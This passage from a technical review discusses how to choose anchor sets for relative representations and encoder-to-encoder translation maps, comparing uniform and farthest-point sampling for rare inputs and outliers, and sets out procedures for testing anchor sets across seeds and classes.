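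The most important control is an equally large set of anchors from all 100 classes, chosen in the same way. Some classes are harder than others, so the useful measure is how much accuracy each class loses when its anchors are removed. Also testing the classifier with its own encoder would show whether accuracy fell because the anchors lost information or because the two encoders' representations differ. Fitting a Procrustes map to the same anchors would extend the comparison to translation maps.

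Each rotation would have 2,000 test photographs from the missing classes. At an accuracy of about 74%, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point for one rotation and 0.4 for all five together, not counting variation between anchor draws. Both encoders stay frozen and need to process each photograph only once, so repeating the whole experiment with ten sets of anchors would take little extra computation.

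## Choosing anchors so that rare inputs are covered

Unlike a held-out class, a rare kind of input has examples in the pool that a selection method could choose as anchors. Uniform selection often misses them. If a kind makes up a share p of the pool, the probability that n random anchors include none of its examples is about (1 − p)^n. The table also shows how many anchors are needed to include such a kind reliably.

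| Share of the pool | Chance that 300 anchors miss it | Anchors for a 95% chance of one example | Anchors for a 95% chance of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 300 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 3,000 | 9,200 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 30,000 | 92,000 |

The last column matters because one anchor may not capture every direction in which a kind of input varies. Most pools also contain many rare kinds. If a pool has twenty, each making up 0.1% of it, then 300 random anchors miss about 15 of them on average, and including all twenty with 95% probability requires about 6,000.

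The pool from which anchors are chosen is itself a sample, so it can miss rare inputs. A random pool of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of a given kind that makes up 0.1% of the data, and then no selection method can help. The pool should therefore be much larger than the anchor set. It can be unpaired, because FPS and k-means can run on the vectors of a single encoder, and only the chosen inputs then need to be translated or captioned.

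### Why distance to an anchor should matter

Let e(x) be the translation error for an input x, meaning the distance between the vector that a translation map produces and the vector that the target encoder produces. Suppose that this error changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If a is the anchor nearest to x, then

e(x) ≤ e(a) + L‖x − a‖.

Every input lies within the covering radius r of its nearest anchor, so the error on any input is at most the largest error at an anchor plus Lr. The radius may well be large because a rare kind of input has no anchor nearby, and in that case adding an anchor of that kind tightens the bound.

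This assumption is called Lipschitz continuity. If the fitted map stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁, and the true relation between the spaces stretches them by at most L₂, then the assumption holds with L = L₁ + L₂.

The previous section's example, in which a straight line through two anchors approximates the curve x + 0.1x², illustrates the bound. With anchors at 0 and 1, the error changes by at most 0.5 per unit between 0 and 3. An input at 3 is 2 away from the nearest anchor, so the bound is 1.0, and the actual error is 0.6. With anchors at 0 and 4, the error changes by at most 0.4 per unit and the nearest anchor is 1 away, so the bound is 0.4, and the actual error is 0.3.

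In practice nobody knows L, because measuring it requires the true vectors of inputs far from any anchor. It also changes when the anchors change, as it did here, because the map depends on them. The general value L₁ + L₂ is usually too large to be useful. For example, it equals 2 when the map and the true relation are both rotations. Two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is then uninformative for inputs with no anchor within a distance of 1 (a cosine similarity of 0.5).

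The assumption can also fail outright. One encoder may give nearly the same vector to "a good film" and "not a good film" while the other separates them clearly. The error then changes sharply between two inputs that the first encoder places almost together, which only a very large L would allow.

The same reasoning applies to relative representations if e(x) measures the difference between the two networks' lists of similarities. That difference is not zero even at an anchor, because only one of the k entries compares the anchor with itself.

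### How much the covering radius reveals

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a similar bound to decide which images people should label for training a classifier, a problem called active learning. Their approach, core-set selection, looks for a small set of images that can represent the whole pool. They proved that if the classifier fits the labelled images perfectly, the gap between its average loss on the pool and on the labelled images is at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. In their experiments on three image datasets, choosing images to reduce the radius beat random selection and every other method they tried.

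In *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, Equilbey (2026) checked whether the bound can explain such results. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound is useful only if it is below 1. For the original bound, this requires a radius smaller than the shortest distance between two images of different classes, divided by the number of classes. Equilbey derives a tighter version that drops the division. Even so, in a pool of 2,000 MNIST digits, farthest-point selection had to choose between 88% and 93% of the images for labelling, depending on the distance measure, before the radius was small enough. At that radius, copying the label of the nearest labelled image would classify the whole pool correctly.

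The radius did not rank selections reliably either. On some datasets, the selection with the smaller radius tended to have the larger gap. These figures are for labelled training images and do not apply directly to anchors, but they show that a bound can be correct and still be far too loose to choose between two sets.

### Farthest-point anchors for a document index

*ERA* (Chivukula, Wang and Yoon, 2026), a paper from Google, contains the most direct test of FPS for a translation map. It considers a search engine whose index holds a vector for every document, all from one encoder. The operator wants to encode queries with a cheaper model, but re-encoding every document would be expensive. The paper's system, ERA (for Embed, Route, Adapt), instead fits a map from the query encoder's space to the index's space, using some of the documents as anchors.

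The index encoder has already processed every document, so FPS can run over the whole collection without encoding anything new, which is normally the step that takes the most computation. Only the chosen documents then have to pass through the query encoder.

Chivukula and colleagues illustrate the argument with 1,000 documents, of which 900 are near-duplicates on one topic and 100 cover distinct topics. A uniform draw of 100 anchors takes about 90 near-duplicates and covers only about 10 of the other topics. FPS would take one near-duplicate and 99 of the other documents, assuming that the near-duplicates are closer to one another than to anything else. The drawback is that 90% of the documents would then share a single anchor.

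The experiment used an index of 3,072-coordinate vectors from gemini-embedding-001 and queries encoded by a small Qwen model as 1,024-coordinate vectors. The map was a two-layer neural network trained to point translated vectors in the right direction. Its loss also included a penalty for making those vectors similar to one another, because a map trained on few anchors can otherwise place all its outputs in a narrow cone.

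The score compares the ten documents that a translated query finds with the ten that the index encoder's own query vector finds, and gives more weight to higher-ranked documents. A perfect match scores 1. The five collections contain scientific claims (SciFact), medical questions (NFCorpus), arguments (ArguAna), financial questions (FiQA) and scientific papers (SciDocs).

| Collection | 100 anchors, FPS | 100, uniform | 400, FPS | 400, uniform | 1,000, FPS | 1,000, uniform |
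|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.241 | 0.142 | 0.568 | 0.361 | 0.670 | 0.563 |
| SciFact | 0.190 | 0.175 | 0.434 | 0.401 | 0.544 | 0.509 |
| NFCorpus | 0.152 | 0.188 | 0.401 | 0.379 | 0.496 | 0.478 |
| FiQA | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.317 | 0.302 |
| SciDocs | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.391 | 0.424 |

FPS helped a lot on ArguAna, where it did as well with 400 anchors as uniform selection did with 1,000. Two earlier methods with different training losses, LEAF and Embedding-Converter, also gained more than 0.2 from FPS there with 400 anchors, so the benefit did not depend on ERA's loss.

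On average across the other four collections, uniform selection scored slightly higher than FPS with 100 anchors, the two methods tied with 400, and FPS scored about 0.01 higher with 1,000. Each score comes from a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance. Chivukula and colleagues attribute FPS's gains to redundant collections and its losses on SciDocs to isolated documents that used up anchors. If they are right, counting the near-duplicates in a collection would help predict whether FPS is worth using.

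The scores are averages over all test queries, so they do not show whether results improved for queries on rare topics. ERA's main experiments do not test FPS either, because they used 4,000 anchors drawn uniformly at random. The paper's 35% gain over LEAF on ArguAna therefore came from the training loss, not the choice of anchors.

### Sending hard queries to the original encoder

ERA also has a router, which sends some queries to the index's own encoder. Those queries need no translation, so poor anchor coverage cannot affect them.

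1. Take the anchor documents and treat them as if they were queries.
2. For each one, find the nearest documents among the anchors, once with the query encoder's vectors and once with the index encoder's.
3. Record the share of documents that appear in both lists.
4. Train a small network to predict that share from the vector of a cheap third encoder.
5. When a real query arrives, send it to the index encoder if the predicted share is below a threshold.

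The third encoder keeps the system from running both expensive encoders on the same query. The threshold comes from the predicted scores of held-out queries, or of held-out anchors if a collection has no spare queries. With a target of 20%, the router sent 10% of FiQA's queries and 40% of ArguAna's.

The table shows search quality, judged against human relevance ratings, for maps and routers trained only on documents. The fifth column gives the calculated result expected from sending the same number of queries at random.

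| Collection | Queries sent | No router | ERA's router | Random choice, expected | Index encoder for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 20.6% | 0.676 | 0.733 | 0.725 | 0.916 |
| FiQA | 10.5% | 0.289 | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.620 |
| NFCorpus | 24.9% | 0.211 | 0.231 | 0.227 | 0.276 |
| ArguAna | 40.4% | 0.312 | 0.449 | 0.442 | 0.633 |
| SciDocs | 38.3% | 0.173 | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.253 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from using the better encoder more often, and very little from picking the right queries.

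Chivukula and colleagues also counted the queries that lost more than 0.6 in search quality through translation. In this test the router had seen additional queries in training and sent exactly 20% of each collection. It caught 57 of the 283 such queries, or 20%, the same share as random choice would catch. By collection, it caught 3 of 8 on SciFact, 8 of 25 on SciDocs, 1 of 3 on NFCorpus, 40 of 195 on ArguAna and 5 of 52 on FiQA. The SciFact result could be chance, since by their calculation a random policy would catch at least three of the eight about one time in five. They describe the router as a safety net for rare failures on some kinds of collection, which seems generous given these totals.

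The router saves time. A call to the index encoder took about 160 milliseconds, while the average query with the router took an estimated 38 to 86 milliseconds.

A router trained on anchors cannot fully replace good coverage, because if the anchors miss a kind of query, the router never trains on it. One alternative, which follows from the error bound, is to send any query that is far from every anchor. ERA's design rules this out because the query encoder would have to run first to measure that distance, but it would suit systems whose query encoder runs locally with little compute.

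Routing by confidence could also raise average quality while leaving the rarest queries no better off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports a similar problem in classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. With standard training, declining more inputs did not steadily improve accuracy on the remaining inputs for every group, but it generally did when training targeted the worst-served group.

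### Outliers and corrupted inputs

FPS chooses anchors based on how far apart inputs are, regardless of how many there are. Fifty photographs of one rare orchid lie close together, so one anchor may cover them all. But if the pool also contains fifty corrupted image files, each may be unlike anything else in it, in which case FPS uses a separate anchor for each file.

*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of ways to choose training subsets, warns that mislabelled and anomalous examples can dominate a selection. Since people seldom know in advance how many such examples a dataset contains, it recommends treating outlier filtering as a core part of selection. Wrong labels affect only methods that use labels, but a mismatched pair can do similar damage to any anchor method.

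To tolerate outliers, Sener and Savarese's method can leave up to 0.01% of the unlabelled images uncovered, which is five in a pool of 50,000. This handles very little corruption. A larger allowance handles more, but an allowance of 0.1% also lets the method skip a genuine kind of image that makes up 0.1% of the pool.

Chivukula and colleagues suggest a variant of FPS that picks an input at a chosen percentile of distance instead of the farthest one. They have not tested it, and it has the same drawback. If the rule always picks at the 99th percentile, a distant kind of input that makes up only 0.1% of the inputs stays beyond that point, and the rule could miss it at every step.

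Isolation is probably a better test than distance alone. Examples of a rare kind usually have a few similar inputs nearby, while a corrupted file often has none. One could therefore remove any input whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. This keeps rare kinds with at least six similar examples in the pool, but loses those with fewer. Identical blank images would pass the filter because they are neighbours of one another, though FPS would choose only one of them as an anchor. If there are only a few hundred anchors, a person can also look at all of them.

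### Common inputs

Placing anchors at the edges of the data leaves fewer for the middle. On the MNIST pool, Equilbey found that the average image was farther from its nearest selected image under farthest-point selection than under random selection. Greedy k-medoids, which adds whichever input most reduces the average distance, gave more accurate classifiers than random selection on both image datasets, with every distance measure tried. On MNIST, farthest-point selection gave less accurate classifiers than random selection when the distance came from pixels or other features computed without labels, but more accurate ones when it came from a network retrained on the growing labelled set.

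Covering a class may not help if the chosen examples are atypical. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) compares ways of choosing 100 training images from a dataset with 100 narrow classes grouped under broader labels.

| Selection of 100 images | Narrow classes included | Accuracy on narrow classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced over the broad labels | 68.3 | 0.266 |
| Farthest-point, balanced over the broad labels | 73.3 | 0.251 |
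| Greedy coverage, no labels | 79.7 | 0.392 |

Farthest-point selection included five more classes than random selection but gave lower accuracy. The paper's explanation is that it picked atypical images and ones on the boundaries between classes. The paper recommends facility location, which maximises the sum, over the pool, of each input's similarity to the nearest chosen input. Like k-medoids, this rewards good average coverage rather than good worst-case coverage.

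Sener and Savarese reached the opposite conclusion about clustering. Their k-medoids baseline did poorly, and they suspected that it failed to sample the tails of the data. The number of images may explain the disagreement. They started from about 1,000 labelled images and added many more, while Equilbey never used more than 148. A random starting set of 1,000 already covers the common inputs well, so adding unusual ones makes more sense at that point. Anchor sets are usually between these sizes.

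### Rarity that the encoder does not show

FPS finds rare inputs only if the encoder places them away from common ones. If an encoder doesn't represent stripes, its vectors for zebras lie among those for horses, so FPS may not pick any zebras. Running FPS in the other encoder's space may solve this, but only if that encoder separates zebras from horses.

The same problem arises with groups of people. In an experiment from *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), sampling for coverage improved the representation of racial groups and made accuracy more equal between them. A sample that mirrored the population gave more accurate predictions for the majority. The paper cautions that coverage sampling relies on marginalised groups lying in sparse regions of the input space. It cites earlier work on summarising image collections, where choosing geometrically diverse pictures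 did not necessarily improve gender balance.

### Evidence from small classes

Several active learning studies used datasets in which some classes were much smaller than others. They chose training examples, not anchors, so their results only suggest what might work for anchors.

*Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) found that core-set selection generally beat random selection on imbalanced image datasets, though not on balanced ones. Methods that favour dense regions could ignore small classes altogether. In extreme cases, one such method became less accurate as it received more labels.

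In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026), core-set selection was the strongest existing method on an imbalanced version of TREC, a question-classification dataset. But on the three smallest classes, the existing methods, including core-set selection, had lower or less consistent accuracy than the paper's new method. Coverage does not seem to guarantee good results on the rarest classes, even where it helps overall.

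*Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification* (2021) added class balancing to farthest-point (core-set) selection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Balancing made little difference when the classes were equal in size, but when they were unequal, core-set selection performed worse without it.

### Quotas for known rare cases

When people can name the cases that are rare or where errors are most serious, the surest method is to reserve some anchors for them. The best evidence for this again comes from training sets. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) reports an experiment on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird and the groups where it does not are small. Classifiers trained on a random 5% of the data averaged 95.3% accuracy but only 40.5% on their worst group. Drawing equal numbers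 from every group raised worst-group accuracy to 88.6%. Average accuracy barely changed, at 95.6%, so it would not have revealed the problem by itself.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues likewise found that balancing classes and groups matched more elaborate methods. They also report that knowing the groups mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. So if a pool contains only ten examples of a rare kind, it seems unwise to use all ten as anchors and leave none for checking the result.

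Rare groups may need smaller quotas among anchors than in a training set, because a classifier has to learn what a rare group looks like, while anchors only have to link two encoders that may already represent it well. If a group's embeddings lie close together, a few anchors could be enough, since more would be nearly parallel to the first ones and add little. Sometimes even a few anchors require new data. For example, a competent driving agent seldom records frames of a spinning car.

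A quota for rare inputs also affects how a translation map is fitted. If 30 of 300 anchors come from a kind of input with a 0.1% share, that kind has 100 times the influence on a least-squares fit that it would have under random sampling. This does no harm when one map can fit all the inputs, but otherwise it makes the map less accurate on common ones. Weighting each anchor in the fit makes the trade-off adjustable, and the weights can reflect how serious an error is for each kind. Relative representations involve no such fit, so the extra anchors only add coordinates.

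Quotas also combine well with FPS. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) keeps a small store of past prompts to reuse in later training. It gives each domain a quota and runs FPS within the domain, so a domain full of outliers can't use up the other domains' share of anchors. If a quota is already partly filled, FPS can start from the examples already chosen, so that new ones differ from them.

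### Mixing uniform and farthest-point anchors

To cover rare cases that nobody has identified, one can combine a uniform sample with farthest point sampling (FPS). Kang, Guibas and colleagues (2020) did this for video search in *Semantic Indexes for Machine Learning-based Queries over Unstructured Data*. Running an accurate object detector on every frame is slow, so their system runs it on a few thousand representative frames and estimates the contents of the others from the most similar representatives. It selects most of the representatives with FPS and adds a small random share to help with questions about averages.

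The researchers tested two kinds of question on footage of a street at night. One asked for the average number of cars per frame, and the other searched for a few frames with unusually many objects. Adding FPS improved both and was critical for the rare frames. Finding rare frames also seems to require more representatives. The system outperformed its rivals on averages with only 50, while the researchers report success on rare frames with 5,000. However, they did not try 50 on the rare frames. Their ablations also removed FPS but never the random share, so they did not test whether the mixture works better than FPS alone.

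*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) combines the two aims in another way when choosing training data. It first discards the hardest examples, many of which may be mislabelled, and then samples from every level of difficulty among the rest. *Mind the Tail* (2026) instead scores a set by the concepts that its images contain. Each concept contributes log(1 + s) to the score, where s is its total strength in the chosen set. The first image with a full-strength concept adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10, so selection moves towards concepts that few chosen images contain. Using this score to choose anchors would require a reliable way to detect the concepts.

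Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 9,890 ordinary ones, 10 of one rare kind, which lie close together, and 100 corrupted files that each lie far from everything else. The table gives the expected make-up of 300 anchors under each of the main options, assuming that a filter can remove all the corrupted files and nothing else.

| Method | Ordinary | Rare kind | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 296.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
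| FPS | 199 | 1 | 100 |
| Filter, then FPS | 299 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter, then 250 uniform and 50 FPS | 299 | 1 | 0 |
| Quota of 5 rare, then 295 uniform from the other kinds | 292 | 5 | 3 |

FPS after filtering and the mixture have the same counts but different ordinary anchors. FPS spreads them towards the edges, while most of the mixture's anchors lie where ordinary inputs are common. A real filter would also make mistakes, the worst of which would be removing the rare kind of input.

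The mixture starts with the uniform anchors. FPS then starts from that whole set, so it only fills gaps. Sener and Savarese's greedy algorithm extends an existing set in this way. The resulting covering radius is at most twice the smallest achievable by adding the same number of inputs to that set.

No published experiment appears to have established the right proportions. For a translation map, a mostly uniform set with a quota for known cases seems safer to start with, because extreme anchors can distort the fit. Relative representations can probably use a larger share of FPS anchors, since a classifier can learn to give little weight to unhelpful coordinates.

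## Testing an anchor set before relying on it

No selection method works best in every setting, so anyone planning to use an anchor set should first test it on their own encoders and data. With frozen encoders, the tests below take little computation beyond training small classifiers.

### The procedure

1. Fix the similarity function, any centring or whitening, and the number of anchors. Learned anchors did well in PARAM's ablation only with the whitened product, so changing the anchors and the similarity function together makes a result hard to interpret.
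2. Compare the set with uniform selection of the same size over several random seeds. Each seed should draw new anchors as well as restart the classifier. For FPS, it should change the starting input.
3. Report accuracy for every class, and for the worst class, alongside the mean.
4. Leave each class out of the anchors in turn, and measure how much accuracy that class loses. Replace the removed anchors with others so that the number stays the same, and keep training the classifier on every class.
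5. Test the system on a reserved set of rare inputs, chosen before selecting any anchors.
6. Repeat the test with deliberately mismatched anchors, for example by shuffling the second network's anchors. Accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing.

Some of these tests have been used in published work. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* and Moschella and colleagues both compare random anchors with other choices over several seeds, keeping the number of anchors fixed. Kucukahmetler and colleagues ran the mismatched control on a similarity score, and applying it to stitching accuracy is a small extension. Worst-group accuracy is a common measure in research on training sets, but stitching studies mostly report averages. Leaving out each class and reserving rare inputs are precautions inferred from the failures described in the previous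 two sections.

The mismatched control needs a score that drops when the anchors are mismatched. In the earlier example of uncentred vectors, the relative representation was (0.93, 0.97). Swapping the two anchors gives (0.97, 0.93), which still has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original. Mean cosine would therefore barely drop, while a classifier that relies on which anchor is closer would misclassify the input. The accuracy achievable by guessing also depends on the data. If 60% of inputs belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class scores 60%.

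### Average accuracy and the worst class

Suppose 99% of inputs are common and 1% are rare. If a system is right on 90% of the common inputs and 20% of the rare ones, its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 20% = 89.3%.

The table compares this system with two others.

| Anchor set | Common inputs | Rare inputs | Overall accuracy | Both kinds weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 89.3% | 55% |
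| Second | 90% | 80% | 89.9% | 85% |
| Third | 91% | 0% | 90.1% | 45.5% |

The third anchor set has the highest overall accuracy but gets every rare input wrong. The second is far more accurate than the first on rare inputs, but its overall accuracy is only 0.6 points higher, a difference that is easy to mistake for variation between seeds.

The worst class's measured accuracy is low partly by chance, because it is the lowest of many noisy scores. CIFAR-100 has 100 test photographs for each fine class. If the true accuracy were 74% for every class, each measured score would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the lowest of the 100 scores would be around 63% on average. Finding the worst class on half of the test data and reporting its accuracy on the other half avoids this problem. When comparing two anchor sets, it is better to compare their accuracy on the same class than to compare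 their minimums.

Small reserved sets are just as noisy. With 20 rare inputs and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 11 points, and reducing it to 2.5 points takes 400 inputs. Even a perfect score on 30 inputs is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%. These figures assume independent inputs, but thirty consecutive frames of one car spinning off a track are closer to a single example. If some frames of that spin are also anchors, the test will be too easy.

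### Which measure to use

Hüttebräucker and colleagues measured the reconstruction error of their translated vectors and the accuracy of the receiver's classifier on them. The reconstruction error is ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the translated vector and z is the vector that the receiver's own encoder would have produced. A lower error usually went with higher accuracy.

The two can differ. For example, suppose the correct vector is (1, 0.1) and the classifier uses only the sign of the second coordinate.

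| Translated vector | Reconstruction error | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 1.00 | Right |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.04 | Wrong |

The first vector has 25 times the error, but all of it lies in a direction that the classifier ignores.

The receiver's own encoder may also be the weaker of the two, in which case a perfect reconstruction of its vectors would reproduce its mistakes. In the same experiments, a classifier trained on vectors from EfficientNet-B0, a small image network, was sometimes more accurate with vectors translated from a stronger encoder than with EfficientNet-B0's own.

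Similarity between latent spaces is also an unreliable guide to accuracy, though it can help track one kind of model during training. Moschella and colleagues trained about 2,000 models on Cora, the network of scientific papers, and compared each one's latent space with that of a high-performing model. As a model trained, its similarity to this reference correlated closely with its accuracy, at 0.955 on average, excluding models whose validation accuracy never reached 0.5.

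Similarity alone is a poor basis for choosing between two architectures. In the forecasting experiments by Kucukahmetler and colleagues, a transformer and a simple feed-forward network had almost the same similarity to the true Lorenz system (0.73 and 0.71), but the transformer's mean squared error was 0.005 and the feed-forward network's was 0.38.

Accuracy can mislead too, at least when the layer connecting the networks is trained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues that good task performance through such a layer doesn't show that two representations match, and recommends also matching the vectors directly. Zero-shot stitching is less prone to this problem because nothing is trained after the networks are joined, but the problem returns if someone fine-tunes a translation map on class labels.

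The right measure therefore depends on the use.

| Use | Main measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | MRR, or how often the true match ranks first | A small pool of candidates makes the task easier. Mean cosine can fall while MRR rises, as it did with FPS. |
| Classification | Accuracy for each class | Low reconstruction error does not guarantee the right label. |
| Rebuilding an image | Error between the output and the original image | The output can look convincing and still be wrong. |
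| Passing on vectors for other software to use | Reconstruction error, including length | Cosine similarity ignores length. |

Images can look convincing even when communication between two networks has failed. Variational autoencoders are trained so that nearly any point in their latent space decodes to a plausible picture. When Moschella and colleagues joined two of them without relative representations, the outputs were plausible pictures of the wrong thing. Looking at the outputs without the originals would not have revealed the failure.

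A pair of networks needs testing in both directions if both will be used. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) recommends this two-way testing for trained connecting layers, and zero-shot results also differ by direction. In Moschella and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, RexNet did much better as the encoder than as the source of the classifier. On ImageNet1k, however, its pairing with ViT-base scored 30.8 with RexNet's encoder and 37.4 with ViT-base's.

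### How much results vary

Published spreads can be hard to interpret because they often mix several sources of variation. Moschella and colleagues stitched four text encoders on DBpedia and reported an average F1 of 80.5 with a standard deviation of 21.1. That standard deviation covers every pairing of different encoders as well as five seeds, so it doesn't measure how much a single pairing varies from run to run.

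The spread also suggests that the scores were lopsided, since one standard deviation above the mean would be more than 100. For example, if ten pairings scored 90 and two scored 33, the mean would be 80.5 and the standard deviation about 21. The paper does not give the individual scores, but a few very low scores seem more likely than twelve mediocre ones. Without stitching, the same encoders using relative representations averaged 97.4, with a standard deviation of only 2.1.

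Their image results list each pairing separately. On the coarse labels of CIFAR-100, the standard deviation between seeds was below 0.9 points for every stitched pairing, but the averages of the twelve pairings have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Pooling the results from all pairings would therefore make a stable method look erratic.

Yu and colleagues pooled retrieval scores across datasets and reported an MRR of 0.298 for cosine similarity, with a standard deviation of 0.395. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot exceed 0.46, so many of the scores must have been close to 0 and others close to 1, with few near the mean.

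Results for a single pairing can still vary a lot. With 300 random anchors and cosine similarity, *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* reported standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.1 points for stitched image encoders, and 2.7 to 7.9 points for French and English review encoders stitched to classifiers from other languages. In Moschella and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, stitched autoencoders using relative representations had an average error of 18.0 with a standard deviation of 12.5.

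### How many seeds to run

Let s be the standard deviation between seeds for one pairing, and Δ the smallest difference worth detecting. For two methods with independent runs and similar spreads, the usual approximation is

n = 16 s² / Δ²

seeds for each method. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ with a 5% significance threshold. The formula treats s as known, so it is sensible to add about two seeds when n is small.

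| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds per method to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 |
| 2 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 8 points | 256 |

Five seeds can reliably detect a two-point difference only when results are very stable. With a standard deviation of 5 points, they can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points. Most of the DBpedia spread of 21.1 probably comes from differences between pairings, so it would be a misuse to put it into the formula, which would give about 1,800 seeds. It makes more sense to compare the two methods within each pairing and then look at the differences.

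In a reinforcement learning example from *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), two versions of an algorithm showed no significant difference with five seeds but a clear one with ten. With ten seeds, their average scores were 3,690 and 5,323, with standard deviations of 1,086 and 1,454. For these values, the formula also gives about ten seeds. Failing to find a difference with five seeds is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

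*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running both methods on about ten pilot seeds and measuring the standard deviation, s, of the difference between their results. The number of seeds needed is then about 8s²/Δ². Pairing the runs reduces this number most when both methods use the same anchors, as in a comparison of similarity functions, because a lucky draw of anchors then helps both. The reduction is smaller when comparing uniform selection with FPS, because they choose different anchors.

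More seeds don't show how an anchor set will work with a new encoder. For that, one has to test more encoders.

An anchor set chosen as the best of ten random draws needs a new test on inputs that weren't used to choose it. If the scores of such sets have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will be about 3 points above the average even if all the sets are equally good and their scores differ only because of noise.

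### Finding the cause of a poor result

The comparison used earlier for ViT-base and ViT-small also helps to locate a problem. If accuracy drops when the classifier uses relative instead of ordinary vectors from its own encoder, this suggests that the relative vectors have lost information. A further drop after stitching suggests that the encoders disagree. If accuracy on ordinary vectors is already poor, changing the anchors is unlikely to help.

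The causes below can overlap, so it is best to change one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops even with the classifier's own encoder, and more anchors of the same kind barely help | Redundant anchors | Compute the effective rank, then replace near-duplicates with more varied inputs and test again. |
| Relative representations work with the classifier's own encoder, but stitching does badly and some anchors' similarities disagree far more than others' | Wrong pairs | Read or view the worst pairs. Fit a translation map without each pair in turn and look for unusually large errors on the omitted pair. |
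| Stitching does badly with every draw of anchors, or almost all similarities are close to 1 | Unsuitable similarity function | Keep the same anchors, centre the vectors, and then try the whitened product. |
| One class without anchors does much worse than it does with ordinary vectors | Missing class | Add a few anchors from that class, retrain the classifier or refit the map, and see whether its accuracy recovers. |
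| The average is good but the reserved rare inputs do badly, especially those far from any anchor | Uncovered rare inputs | Compare accuracy with distance to the nearest anchor, then add anchors of that kind from outside the reserved set. |
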